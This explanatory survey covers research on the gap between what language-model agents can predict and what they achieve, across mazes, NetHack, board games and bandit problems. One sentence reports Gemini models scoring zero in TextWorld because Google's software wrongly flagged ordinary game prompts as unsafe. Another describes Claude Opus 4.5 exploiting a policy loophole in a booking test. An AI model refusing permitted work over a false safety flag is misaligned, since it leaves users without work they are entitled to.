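# Measuring the gap between what language models can predict and what they can bring about

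## What it means to predict an outcome and to bring it about

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Most people use these models to answer questions, and early tests mostly consisted of questions too. Developers now also connect a model to software that carries out the model's choices, so that it can run commands on a computer, handle a customer's refund or play a game. They then check whether the model completed the task. A high score on questions does not guarantee success at these tasks, because a model can describe a situation correctly and still act badly in it. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and to study why.

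In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, into a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text characters. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square. At every step it saw the whole map and chose left, right, up or down. Sometimes it walked into a wall. In three such collisions, the researchers separately asked the model about the same position, and it correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. Three cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show that lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation of a bad move.

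Prediction competence is how accurately a model states what is the case, what will happen, or what would follow from an action. Control competence is how reliably a model's own actions bring about a specified outcome. A knowing-doing gap occurs when a model states or computes the right answer about a situation and then does not act on it. This is narrower than a difference between the two competences. For example, a model that can correctly identify where the walls are but cannot work out a route has weak control but no knowing-doing gap, because it never stated or computed the right route.

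Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the outcome of a task, meaning the state of the world when the task ends, from what the model reports. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Test designers can also specify the desired outcome badly. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked this as a failure.

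Much of the interest in this gap comes from people who want to foresee dangerous autonomy, the ability to carry out long, harmful plans without human help. A model that can explain every step of such a plan may still be unable to complete it.

### Four things that go by the name of knowledge

Studies of this subject use "knowledge" for at least four different things, and the maze has an example of each.

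Some knowledge applies to any maze of the same kind, such as knowing that a locked door needs a key and knowing to fetch the key first. Exam-style benchmarks measure this general knowledge, which does not determine which way to step at a given moment.

The model needs to know the present state of the situation, such as which square it stands on and whether it already holds the key. All of this is visible in the maze, but in most practical work some of it is hidden, and the agent has to infer it from incomplete or noisy observations, which is called state estimation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested knowledge of the present state with short factual questions about whether the last action succeeded, what the agent was carrying, and whether the policy permitted a particular refund.

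A system can also predict the result of a possible action, for example that stepping left into a wall will leave the agent where it is. The part of the system that makes these predictions is its world model, which may be inside the language model or in a separate program. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a situation from a text game about household chores and an action, and asked what the game would display next. A second language model judged about 46% of the predictions correct.

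A model can also predict the probability of a future event. The event may be one the model cannot affect, like an election, or it may be the model's own success, like getting to the goal square. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except within Anthropic's Claude family, so a model's ability to predict its own success does not necessarily improve with its general knowledge.

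Barkan and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why the four should be kept separate. They offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for solving a programming task and cost a dollar for failing it, with tasks chosen so that a model could solve about half. Many models accepted far too many contracts because they overestimated their chances of success. Their choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they had stated, but profits alone would not distinguish this error from a failure to act on accurate predictions.

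### How a model becomes an agent

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it observes, acts and sees the result of its action. The model only turns text into text, so it needs other software, called the harness or scaffold, to run the loop. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness. In each turn, the harness assembles a text with the goal, the rules, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model takes this text and outputs an action. The harness carries out the action, such as running a command or calling a booking system, and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

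An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A policy can be explicit, like "every Monday, order enough to bring the stock back to eighty units". A language model's policy is learned rather than written down, so the only way to find out what the model will do in a given situation is usually to put it in that situation and observe what it does.

Control competence therefore belongs to the model and the harness together, and the same model can have more or less of it depending on how its information is arranged. Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which a log of events settled certain facts, and an ordered list of rules determined the right action given those facts. One of the systems they tested was JEV, a commercial model that picks from a list of options in about a fifth of a second without writing out any reasoning. JEV answered questions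 about the facts almost perfectly, and when given the facts alone, it chose the right action every time. When given the raw log, it had to find the facts and apply the rules in one step, and it was right 79% of the time. With no change to the model, accuracy rose to 97% when the researchers put JEV's own earlier answers next to the log, and to more than 99% when a few lines of ordinary code applied the rules to those answers.

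Results like this are why elicitation matters. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, a harness or further training. If testers refined the questions but used the first harness that worked, the measured gap between knowing and doing can partly reflect that difference in effort.

### Scoring forecasts and scoring actions

The usual score for probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give a weather forecaster no reason to state anything but an honest probability. For events that either happen or don't, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

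$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version also counted the error on "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2, double the modern scale.)

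Two imaginary models each attempt 100 tasks and forecast their chance of success on each one. Model A forecasts 5% for every task and succeeds on 5, while Model B forecasts 60% and succeeds on 60.

$$B_A = \frac{5(0.05-1)^2 + 95(0.05-0)^2}{100} = 0.0475$$

$$B_B = \frac{60(0.60-1)^2 + 40(0.60-0)^2}{100} = 0.24$$

Model A predicts much better by this score, though Model B is much better at controlling the outcome. Reducing each model to one number for "the gap" doesn't work. Subtracting the Brier score from 1 gives something resembling accuracy, and subtracting the success rate from that gives a gap of 0.90 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B. But A's gap is large because it fails and correctly predicts that it will, not because it leaves information unused.

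The two scores are in different units and are not independent. Brier showed that a forecaster who always gives the same probability does best by choosing the rate at which the event occurs. In the modern form of the score, that forecaster gets $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rate. Both imaginary models get this score, and neither can tell an easy task from a hard one. A's Brier score is lower only because its near-certain failure is easy to predict, so getting better at the tasks could make that score worse.

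Actions have their own scores. The simplest is the success rate on a single attempt. Because models give different answers on different runs, researchers also report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ contain no success. With one success in 32 attempts, pass@1 is 3%, pass@8 is 25% and pass@32 is 100% for the same model on the same task. A high pass@k is thus weak evidence of control unless failed attempts are acceptable and something can pick out the attempt that worked. Anthropic describes a stricter measure for cases where failures are not acceptable, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time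 succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, provide a real counterpart to Models A and B. They asked three models for their chance of success on tasks at a computer's command line and then let each try every task 32 times. On a set of 100 tasks the results were:

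| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Brier score of its own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (large) | 72.8% | 92.0% | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B (small) | 55.1% | 84.0% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 42.0% | 85.0% | 0.40 |

In this group, the best agent is also the best forecaster, but none of the three forecasts well. Using each model's overall success rate as its forecast for every task would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted that they had an 88% chance of success; GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

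### Four ways to measure the gap

The most direct way to measure this gap is to question a model and then watch it act in the same situation. Li and colleagues did this with 19,663 situations from household games, customer service, web browsing and coding, asking the model each factual question and its choice of action separately. GPT-6.1, the only model in the study that reasons before answering, got every fact right in 94% of situations and chose the right action in 88%. In 85% of the situations where it chose the wrong action, it had every fact right.

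A good part of the apparent knowing-doing gap in that last figure has other causes. Searching ahead in the three simulated games showed that many of these "wrong" actions were as good as the official answer: 34% in one game, 64% in another and 96% in the third. In customer service, most of GPT-6.1's errors came from checking once more before making a change, which the scoring penalized. The facts tested may also not be enough to determine the right action. If two situations share all the same answers but call for different actions, a wrong action after right answers proves little. In the 1,200 built situations, where the facts did determine the right action, GPT-6.1 made 86 errors and had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of them. Questioning a model and watching it act can show that it did not act on something it could report, but cannot show why, or that it knew everything the decision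 required. A right action does not prove knowledge either, since the six most accurate systems chose correctly in 62–70% of the situations where they had got a fact wrong.

Another approach is to compare the agent with a fair reference policy, one with exactly the same information as the agent. This restriction matters because a card player who loses to someone who can see every hand may still have played well. Deb and Krishnan (2026) built such a policy for a simulated supply chain in *STOCKTAKE*. The comparison can show how much better the agent could have done with the information it had. But it cannot show whether the agent misread the situation or chose the wrong action unless someone also grades the agent's beliefs, and it works only in environments simple enough to compute the reference policy.

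Researchers can also change what a model knows and see whether its actions improve. Che and colleagues trained one copy of a model to predict the true results of actions and another to predict results taken from unrelated moments in the game. The second copy predicted far worse but completed almost as many tasks. The change can be as small as a line in the prompt. On household tasks, Li and colleagues found that giving JEV all the relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16. Such experiments can show whether a particular piece of knowledge improves a model's actions, but not whether other knowledge, or the same knowledge in a stronger model, would have the same effect.

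Finally, researchers can compare scores across many models, rather than study single decisions, to see whether models that do well on knowledge tests also do well as agents. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two tests always rank the models in the same order. Part of that correlation arises because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Such comparisons can show whether knowledge and performance as an agent tend to rise together, but not how any one model uses its knowledge or why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that the scores would look much the same whether one underlying ability drove all of them or developers were working on everything at once.

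## Games whose rules the models already know

Games make it easy to question a model and then watch it act. The rules are fixed, the program keeps score, and the text that models learn from includes players' guides to popular games. A model that loses such a game may well be able to explain the rule that made it lose. *BALROG* (2024), a set of six games assembled by Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, introduced the phrase "knowing-doing gap" to research on language-model agents.

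### Six games and a score from 0 to 100

| Game | What the player does | What the score measures | Time a person needs to master it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions on a small grid, such as fetching a key | Task completed (100) or not (0) | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores rooms and uses objects by typed commands | Share of subtasks completed | Minutes |
| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools and survives in a simplified Minecraft | Share of milestones reached | Hours |
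| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing around the words that make up the rules | Puzzle solved (100) or not (0) | Hours |
| MiniHack | Gets through short mazes, fights and boulder puzzles built from parts of NetHack | Task completed (100) or not (0) | Hours |
| NetHack | Fetches an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and brings it back up | How often people who got that far went on to win | Years |

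A program generates each game afresh, so a model is unlikely to have seen the layout before. Models play each task 5 to 25 times, according to Epoch AI's scoring guide, *BALROG*.

NetHack needed its own measure because the points awarded in the game are a poor guide to progress: winners can finish with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to work out how often players won after reaching a given level of the dungeon, or a given experience level for their character. An agent's progress is the higher of the two figures:

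$$\text{progress} = \max\big(P(\text{win}\mid\text{dungeon level}),\; P(\text{win}\mid\text{experience level})\big)$$

The starting levels count as 0% and a win counts as 100%. If a game scores 2%, about 2% of the people who got that far went on to win. The model's own chance of winning may be much lower, since it may play the rest of the game far worse than they did. A model can also raise its score by rushing down the stairs, even with a character too weak to survive at the bottom. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also points out that the route through the dungeon isn't a straight line, because players backtrack and enter side branches.

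The researchers gave each model the rules, a list of legal actions and its 16 most recent observations, and asked for the next action. The scores date from 2024 and are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in text-only play, 32.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o with 32.3%. No model solved any of MiniHack's boulder puzzles. In NetHack the best average was 1.6%, from o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only the third level of the dungeon.

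### Rotten food and the stairs out of the dungeon

A NetHack game begins on the top level of the dungeon, and climbing the stairs from there ends the game at once. Models often did this soon after starting, even though they correctly described it as instant death when Paglieri and colleagues asked them about it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, which it called very dangerous when asked. Models also died from overeating, although their instructions advised against it.

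The researchers wrote five questions about beginners' mistakes: eating rotten food, overeating, leaving by the top stairs, turning a monster invisible and praying to an angry god. They graded each of seven models on whether its answer was accurate, whether it concluded that a player should avoid the action, and whether it avoided the action in play. They gave no grade for play if the situation never came up. The models generally knew to avoid these mistakes, sometimes for the wrong reasons, but they often ate rotten food or left by the top stairs anyway.

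This comparison was not entirely fair to the models as players. A question about the consequences of eating rotten food already hints at the danger, while in the game a model has to notice it unprompted. NetHack also doesn't mark old corpses as spoiled, so the player has to remember how long ago the monster died, and these agents could see only their last 16 observations. An agent that ate a bad corpse may have known the rule but not realized that the corpse had spoiled, which is a failure of state estimation. The stairs are a better example of a knowing-doing gap, because the agent can see which level it is on and needs no memory to apply the rule.

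The models also had to name an action without first writing out any reasoning. That may have mattered, since o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored close to three times as high on NetHack as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next-best model in text-only play. But both scores were very low, and each model played only five games. The questionnaire shows that models sometimes did what they had just called a mistake, but it is too coarse to show how often.

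### NetHack since 2024

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, now lists a NetHack progression of 6.8% on the benchmark by Paglieri and colleagues, more than four times the best score of 2024. Outside the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a full game on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns, as the blogger Kenny reported in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026). It was the model's third attempt and, as far as Kenny could determine, the first recorded win by a language-model agent.

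In January, Kenny built a harness by hand, convinced that a carefully designed interface was the way to win, but several models struggled with it. In September, Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny did not read the code. This harness added some structure to the text on the screen, let the model send several actions at once, used small programs for tedious work and kept the model's memory in files. Astra also had access to the game's source code while playing.

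The model, the harness and the available information therefore all changed between January and September, and we can't tell from one win how much each contributed. Astra built the harness, so at least part of the harness's improvement came from the improvement in the model.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a cleaner comparison. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories.

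| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Someone who had tested Astra only at low effort in the standard harness would have concluded that it could not handle unfamiliar games. In the other harness, at maximum effort, it completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished them. Unlike NetHack, these games are new to the model, so the figures don't measure how much of the NetHack win was due to the harness. They show that a harness can make a capable model look weak by discarding what the model has worked out.

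Winning one game in three attempts also falls short of reliable control. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) argue that AI wins so far have been narrow and have relied on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company whose own system can, within five minutes, find a way to win from nearly 80% of NetHack's random starting points. This shows that most starting points are winnable, but the system isn't a fair reference policy for Astra because it searches through many possible continuations of a game, while a player has one life.

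A program can win NetHack without being able to explain it. In 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won by predicting the random numbers the game would generate, according to Ryan and colleagues. The game's developers soon closed the loophole.

### Practice at an obscure board game

NetHack guides are all over the web, and a model's skill at the game may come partly from them. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a game chosen because models were unlikely to have memorized it. Earthborne Rangers is a board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. An agent plays the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. It has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards. It plays the same five days repeatedly, keeping notes in files. The agent is told that only the last few playthroughs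 count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

At the launch in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player had reached. These models did better than those of a year earlier only because they started from a higher score.

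Much of the trouble was tactical. Damage in this game takes the form of "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. The deck starts with 24 cards. If ordinary play uses up one card a round and fatigue removes another $f$, the deck lasts $24/(1+f)$ rounds, which reproduces the figures that Epoch AI gives:

$$\text{expert: } \frac{24}{1+0.6} = 15 \qquad \text{GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8: } \frac{24}{1+2.1} \approx 7.7 \qquad \text{random play: } \frac{24}{1+3.5} \approx 5.3$$

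The agents lasted about half as long as the expert, and only two or three rounds longer than a player choosing at random. They often went for an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue.

The models also experimented very little. A player can choose from 32 basic types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another.

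Epoch AI then gave the models the knowledge they had failed to gather, in a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. Scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives, a modest gain given that the guide was close to an answer key. A later version, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, had a larger effect. Li and colleagues similarly found that JEV improved more when given the next sub-goal than when given a list of the relevant facts. The later guide may have contained better advice, but it also left the models less to work out for themselves.

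By October 2026 the July result no longer held for the newest models. Epoch AI measures learning by giving a model ten playthroughs in one run and only two in another, and subtracting the scores:

$$\text{learning score} = S_{10} - S_{2}$$

Each $S$ is the better of the last two playthroughs in that run. For the models available in July, the learning score was negative or too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 5.5 later gained 5 objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained between 2 and 3.

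Total scores rose too. In the summer Epoch AI paid 15 people to learn the game under similar conditions, and 13 of them stayed with it. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average scored above the median person, and have occasionally matched the best. Astra's first results depended heavily on a single card that lets a player bypass much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had also used it. Epoch AI has since removed the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it. Earlier models could read the card, and some had played it, but none had worked out how much it could do. It looks more like they failed to see what follows from a rule than that they failed to act on something they already understood.

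The harness also affects scores here. When the record of a game grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Epoch AI compared compaction after 250,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, with compaction close to the limit of what each model can process. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. GPT-5.5's gain amounts to nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide added. In informal trials, however, the July models did not improve significantly with code execution or with two more elaborate harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

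Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, concluded in July that the test did not bring out the models' full ability. The agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes, so the auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganize them. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. It accepts that the models could therefore probably achieve higher scores.

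### Going around in circles

Notes and practice don't help an agent much if it doesn't notice when its plan has failed. Ziomek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM-WikiRace*, where a model must get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Models that knew enough about the subject matter still failed to replan and to escape from loops. Knowing that two topics are related helps a model pick a promising link, but it also has to keep track of its path to realize that it has returned to the same page.

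Paglieri and colleagues had seen similar behavior in a TextWorld task in which the agent looks for a coin in a house of 40 rooms. Agents returned to rooms they had already explored and missed other parts of the house, and GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. Following each branch to its end before turning back would have been efficient. But the agents could see only their last 16 observations and had no record of the rooms they had visited before that, so the harness may have caused some of the wandering.

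Much newer models can also get stuck. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system. Then an exploding monster called a Creeper killed it, and it spent several hours just farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

### Screens, controls and patience

A model can score low in a game for reasons that have little to do with how it uses knowledge. It may misread the screen, mishandle the controls or fail to keep playing well over thousands of repetitive turns. Problems of this kind lowered some of the 2024 scores. When Paglieri and colleagues added a picture of the game to the text description in Baba Is AI, the score of Llama 3.2 90B fell from 43.9% to 21.9%. Both Gemini models scored zero in TextWorld because Google's software wrongly flagged the prompts as unsafe, so those zeros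 don't show how well the models play. But misreading pictures cannot be the main explanation for the low scores, because models also scored very low in NetHack and MiniHack when they received only text.

A better test keeps the screen and the controls the same and changes only the difficulty. Epoch AI's SpireClimb comes close. The model plays Slay the Spire, a video game about building a deck of cards, by clicking on the screen. Leading models could barely beat the game only months before the results came out (Chen 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). GPT-6 Astra now wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model that wins 98% of its runs can evidently read the screen and work the controls, so most of the drop at the hardest difficulty must come from its decisions, although a misplaced click also does more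 harm at that difficulty. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting.

Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and models know a lot about it. To see how much this knowledge helped, the researchers also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, while top human players win about 95%. That setting is easier than the original's hardest setting. Mantell and Stewart take Astra's result as a sign that the scores on the original didn't come from prior knowledge alone.

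Patience is harder to measure separately, because small errors also compound over a long game. Astra's 141 hours in Minecraft suggest that a current model can keep playing for a long time, though not necessarily that it does anything useful.

EBR-bench is the least open to this objection. The game involves very little spatial reasoning, the agent can consult the rules, and models that struggle with the map get a text tool for finding routes. Even so, an agent that takes on too much fatigue may never have worked out the better move. It would then have weak control but no knowing-doing gap. To check whether the agent knew the better move, researchers have to know the best move and ask the model for it. That is difficult in a game this large and much easier in a bandit problem, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

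## Small decisions with a known right answer

In a bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines, called arms, that each pay out at random around their own hidden average. The player pulls one arm per turn, sees the payout, and tries to collect as much as possible over a fixed number of turns. The player has to divide those turns between exploration (learning about poorly known arms) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). The full record fits in a few lines of text, so a researcher can calculate a good choice at every turn and check whether the model calculated it too.

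### A rule for trying uncertain arms

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest one. The score is the arm's average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about the arm. In a simple version,

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average payout of arm $a$ and $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pulled it. (Standard versions also let the bonus grow slowly with the total number of turns.) An arm that the player has never pulled has an infinite score, so the rule tries every arm once before it compares them.

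Suppose a player has made six pulls on three arms:

| Arm | Pulls | Average payout | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| C | 0 | Unknown | Infinite | Infinite |

The rule selects C. If C pays nothing, its score becomes 0 + 1 = 1.00, and the next pull goes to B, even though A has the higher average. B has been pulled only twice, so its true average could easily be higher than A's. A player who always chose the highest average would have pulled A both times and might never have found out whether B or C was better.

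### Calculating the right arm and pulling another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave bandit problems to three Gemma 2 models, which Google released openly in 2024. The models have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They are far behind current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers first let the models play in their own way. With ten arms and 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. They rarely tried a new arm after the first ten turns. When the researchers told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms.

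The researchers then tested the largest model on 64 bandit problems. They prompted it to write out the UCB rule, calculate every arm's score and act on the result. They counted the model as knowing the answer if the arm that scored highest in its calculation also had the highest true score, so small arithmetic errors didn't matter. They called an action optimal if the model pulled that arm, and greedy if it pulled the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

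The calculation was right on 87% of turns. On those turns, the model pulled the optimal arm 21% of the time and the greedy arm 58% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for right calculations and 64% for greedy choices.)

Under these definitions, once a player has tried every arm, the greedy arm and the optimal arm are the same, and the researchers counted such choices as optimal. Every choice counted as greedy was therefore made while at least one arm was still untried. The model kept choosing an arm it had already tried, immediately after its own calculation had ranked an untried arm first. This is a much clearer knowing-doing gap than the rotten food in NetHack, because nothing was hidden and the model's calculation was in the same response as its action.

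The model could choose well among arms it had some data on. When the researchers made it try every arm once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. Its weakness was exploration, as it was for the board-game agents that kept to one type of deck.

Departing from UCB isn't always a mistake. With 20 arms and only 50 turns, the two larger models did better than UCB, which uses many of its turns to explore and has few left to benefit from what it learns. But in the test with written calculations, the model had instructions to follow the rule, so its greedy choices still count as failures to act on what it had worked out.

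### Training models on the results of their actions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that lead to good results. Schmied and colleagues used it on the two smaller Gemma models, which wrote out their reasoning, pulled an arm and received the payout as a reward. Training narrowed the gap between both models' payouts and those of a player who always pulls the best arm. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of them than before. Adding a reward for trying each new arm during training had a larger effect, raising the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%.

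Before training, the smallest model often repeated whichever action appeared most often in its record, even when that action brought low rewards. Training also reduced the share of such choices from 70% to 35% when the record contained few repetitions, but the share stayed high when there were many.

The trained models explored more, but these results don't show how much training narrowed the gap between calculation and choice, because the 87% figure comes from the largest model and the training results come from the other two.

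In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about scientific papers, and tested the original and trained models on a three-armed version of the UCB test. The model first learned from worked examples in which an agent drafts a plan and then follows it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and the drafts that led to them. After a correct calculation, the original model chose the right arm 41.6% of the time and the trained model 50.3%. Some of the habit of following through on a plan may therefore have carried over from reading papers to bandits.

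The improvement is modest and was measured on a small part of the test. Out of 3,200 turns, the original model calculated correctly on about 440 (13.7%) and the trained model on about 530 (16.5%). Naming one of the three arms at random would have been right a third of the time, so both models must often have failed to produce a usable calculation. Their main problem was working out the right answer. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the worked examples.

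### Splitting a bad move into two losses

In the UCB test, the model writes down what it knows. Okcu and colleagues instead tried to infer what gpt-oss-20b believed and preferred in a maze where it had to fetch a key and reach a goal. They analyzed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions and compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact off a model's internal activity, estimated the agent's beliefs about its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Inverse reinforcement learning estimated the agent's preferences by inferring what values would explain its choices.

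These two estimates make it possible to divide the cost of a bad move into two parts. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to being in state $s$. Let $V(s,a)$ be the value it attaches to the place where action $a$ would lead from $s$, and let $c$ be the action it chose. The expected regret of that choice is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_a V(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[V(s,c)\big]$$

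The first term is what someone who knew the true state could expect to get by choosing the best action in each case. That is an unfair standard for an agent that is unsure where it is. A fairer one is the best single action given the same uncertainty, which is worth $\max_a \mathbb{E}_q[V(s,a)]$. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_a \mathbb{E}_q[V(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_q[V(s,c)]}_{R} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_a V(s,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_q[V(s,a)]}_{I}$$

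$R$ is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best action according to its own beliefs. $I$ is the value of perfect information, how much more value the agent could expect if it knew the true state before choosing. Neither can be negative.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it is on square X and a 30% chance that it is on square Y. Going left is worth 1 on X and 0 on Y, and going right is worth the reverse. The agent goes right, which has an expected value of 0.3. Going left would have been worth 0.7, and knowing the square would have guaranteed 1. So $R$ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, $I$ is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the expected regret is 0.7.

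The averages for gpt-oss-20b were:

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

If we take the results at face value, reasoning made the model's moves fit its beliefs much better, but the beliefs became vaguer. The increase in $I$ canceled about half of the improvement in $R$.

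The probes are the weak point. In states outside their training data, they identified the agent's exact square in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and only 13.1% after it. A random guess among the 39 open squares would be right in 2.6% of cases, so the probes did capture some information about the agent's position, and after reasoning they were within one square in 60.8% of cases. But an error of one square can change which moves run into a wall.

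The model probably wasn't that confused. It had the whole map at every step, and when the researchers asked it about the neighboring walls in 15 positions, it was right every time, while the probes made errors. The increase in $I$ may come from the probes becoming less accurate about the agent's position rather than the model becoming less certain of it.

The same problem could explain part of the fall in $R$. If the agent in the example above had given each square a 50% chance, left and right would both have been worth 0.5, and $R$ would have been zero whichever way it went. Vaguer beliefs tend to bring the expected values of different actions closer together, which makes any choice look more consistent. $R$ also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct, but the estimated beliefs became vaguer there too. The estimated preferences are also rough. In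 new states, they predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning, with four moves to choose from. The fall in $R$ is therefore fairly weak evidence that reasoning narrowed the gap.

Okcu and colleagues also ran an experiment that depends less on the probes. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The probability it gave to its eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, and its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. For a smaller set of decisions, they also asked the model six factual questions at each point. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and in 66 of those it still answered all six questions correctly.

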